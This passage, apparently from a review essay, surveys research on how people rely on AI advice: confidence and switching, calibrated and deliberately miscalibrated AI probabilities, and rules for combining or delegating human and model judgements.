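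People who, unlike those participants, have a real opinion of their own give a lot of weight to their confidence in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Participants got only 49.8% of answers right after seeing the AI's predictions, although the researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

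An AI's stated confidence may influence people less than designers expect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, reports that the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question had more effect, increasing appropriate switching by 12%.

With enough feedback, users might learn for themselves when to defer. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that alignment makes this easier. With four levels of user confidence and 13 AI probabilities, as in the card game, a user who assumes nothing must learn the right decision for each of 52 combinations. Under perfect alignment, the best rule uses a single threshold on the AI's probability for each level of her confidence, so she needs to learn only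 four thresholds.

The team tested this with learning algorithms rather than people, using data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for thresholds made fewer serious mistakes than one that learned each combination separately, except on the income task, where alignment was poor. The analysis assumes that the user learns the outcome whatever she decides, but radiologists who dismiss an AI's flag usually do not learn the outcome.

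### When miscalibrated confidence helps

In two experiments, people did better with a miscalibrated AI, but the miscalibration that helped went in opposite directions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used the same four tasks, with advice that was right about 80% of the time. The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers. With this ordinary advice, people's accuracy rose from 64–73%, depending on the task, to 74–77%. They were still less accurate than the advice, and they changed their response only about half the time.

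Vodrahalli and colleagues then built a statistical model of how people react to advice and used it to choose how far to exaggerate the stated confidence. The exaggerated advice improved people's final answers, probably because they had been making too little use of advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. If the advice were less accurate than their judgment, exaggeration would push them towards its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

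In November 2026, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reported a benefit from an AI that was not confident enough. The experiment asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images with feedback on the true answer. They then judged another 100, seeing the AI's prediction after each one, and finally a test set with neither feedback nor AI. The AI was right about 94% of the time, and each group of 100 people saw its predictions in a different form:

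- the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model and had a calibration error of 0.036
- recalibrated probabilities, with an error of 0.005 and more than 80% of images at or below 10% or at or above 90%
- the words "blast" or "non-blast" alone

(Calibration error here is the squared measure from Murphy's split of the Brier score.)

Seeing the cautious probabilities reduced people's own calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' errors hardly changed. The improvement was 0.026 larger than in the recalibrated group (95% interval 0.013 to 0.039) and 0.021 larger than in the group that saw only words. Before seeing the AI's advice, a typical participant in the cautious group was right roughly 70% of the time when they said 95%. Afterwards, they were right about 83% of the time.

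These participants learned to be less certain in general. They copied the AI's level of certainty without learning which images warranted it. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, and there was no clear evidence that the cautious display made people better at identifying blasts.

This weakens one argument for calibrated advice, that people will learn good calibration by seeing it. A highly accurate, calibrated AI must be nearly certain most of the time, which sets a poor example for overconfident novices. Caution would not necessarily help people who are already underconfident. The result is much weaker evidence about when to defer, because participants made their final judgements alone. The answer key was the unanimous verdict of three pathologists, so the experiment also cannot test an AI that is right when experts are wrong.

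Displaying cautious probabilities could harm actual decisions. If an AI is right 97% of the time on some images but displays 85%, a user who needs 90% certainty will wrongly ignore it. The helpful distortion seems to depend on the purpose and the user, with exaggeration for people who ignore good advice and caution for people who are too sure of themselves, and a single number can't include both. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labeling any altered signal meant for teaching, which seems right.

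### Combining judgements and delegating decisions

If people weigh AI advice badly, a fixed procedure might weigh it for them. Nalisnick and colleagues study procedures that combine the human's and the model's judgements into one probability, and others that assign each case to either the human or the model. They assume that both start out calibrated within some grouping of the cases, and examine how the procedures affect that calibration.

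Common ways of combining human and model judgements can keep the model's calibration but lose the human's, because they use the model's full probability but only the human's verdict. A "no" is recorded the same way whether the human thought the chance was 45% or 5%. Suppose a model gives 80% to 200 claims that specialists reject, 100 of them narrowly and 100 firmly. If 70 of the first group and 30 of the second are true, a procedure that doesn't distinguish narrow from firm rejections should assign 50% to all 200. That figure is calibrated overall, but it is 20 points too low for the narrow rejections and 20 points too high for the firm ones.

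Even the best possible combining rule has this fault. In simulations by Nalisnick and colleagues, its average calibration error within the human's own groups was 9 percentage points when the human and the model had overlapping information and 14 when their information was independent. The team suggests collecting several human judgements per case, or calibrating the model to the human's groups, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed. Where experts can state probabilities, recording them would also keep much of the information that is lost when only a verdict is recorded, even if the probabilities need correcting.

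The method that assumes independent errors counts shared evidence twice, so a better-calibrated model does not always make a better team. When Nalisnick and colleagues combined an image classifier's predictions with people's labels for the same photographs, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combination. It did give the best combination in a test on skin lesions, where a simulated human knew only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, none of which the classifier saw.

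Delegation avoids mixing the two judgements, but its accuracy depends on the rule that decides who answers. Suppose a model is right on 80% of one type of claim. On half of these claims, specialists have information unavailable to the rule and are right 95% of the time. On the other half, they are right 55% of the time. Their average is 75%, so the rule should send every claim to the model, for an accuracy of 80%. If the rule could distinguish the two halves and send the first to the specialists, accuracy would be 87.5%. Making the model better calibrated would not produce this gain.

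Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a rule with enough information about when the experts are right might make them unnecessary. They consider combination the more natural choice when experts have a lot of private information.

A policy that lets a model override experts is a form of delegation, so a cutoff on the model's confidence alone is a poor basis for it. A rule such as "override above 90%" doesn't account for how likely the experts are to be right on the same claims. If the model is aligned with the experts, the best rule has a separate cutoff for each level of their confidence. The hospital planner might follow the model at 70% when specialists put a drug trial at 45%, but require 95% when they put it at 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and she would have to set the real cutoffs from past disagreements. Some might be so high that the model should never override the specialists.

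Such a rule still leaves out what only the specialists know. They should therefore state a probability before seeing the model's, then have a chance to revise it, giving their reasons. Judging by the experiments, the revised probability may not be better, so the organization should score both.
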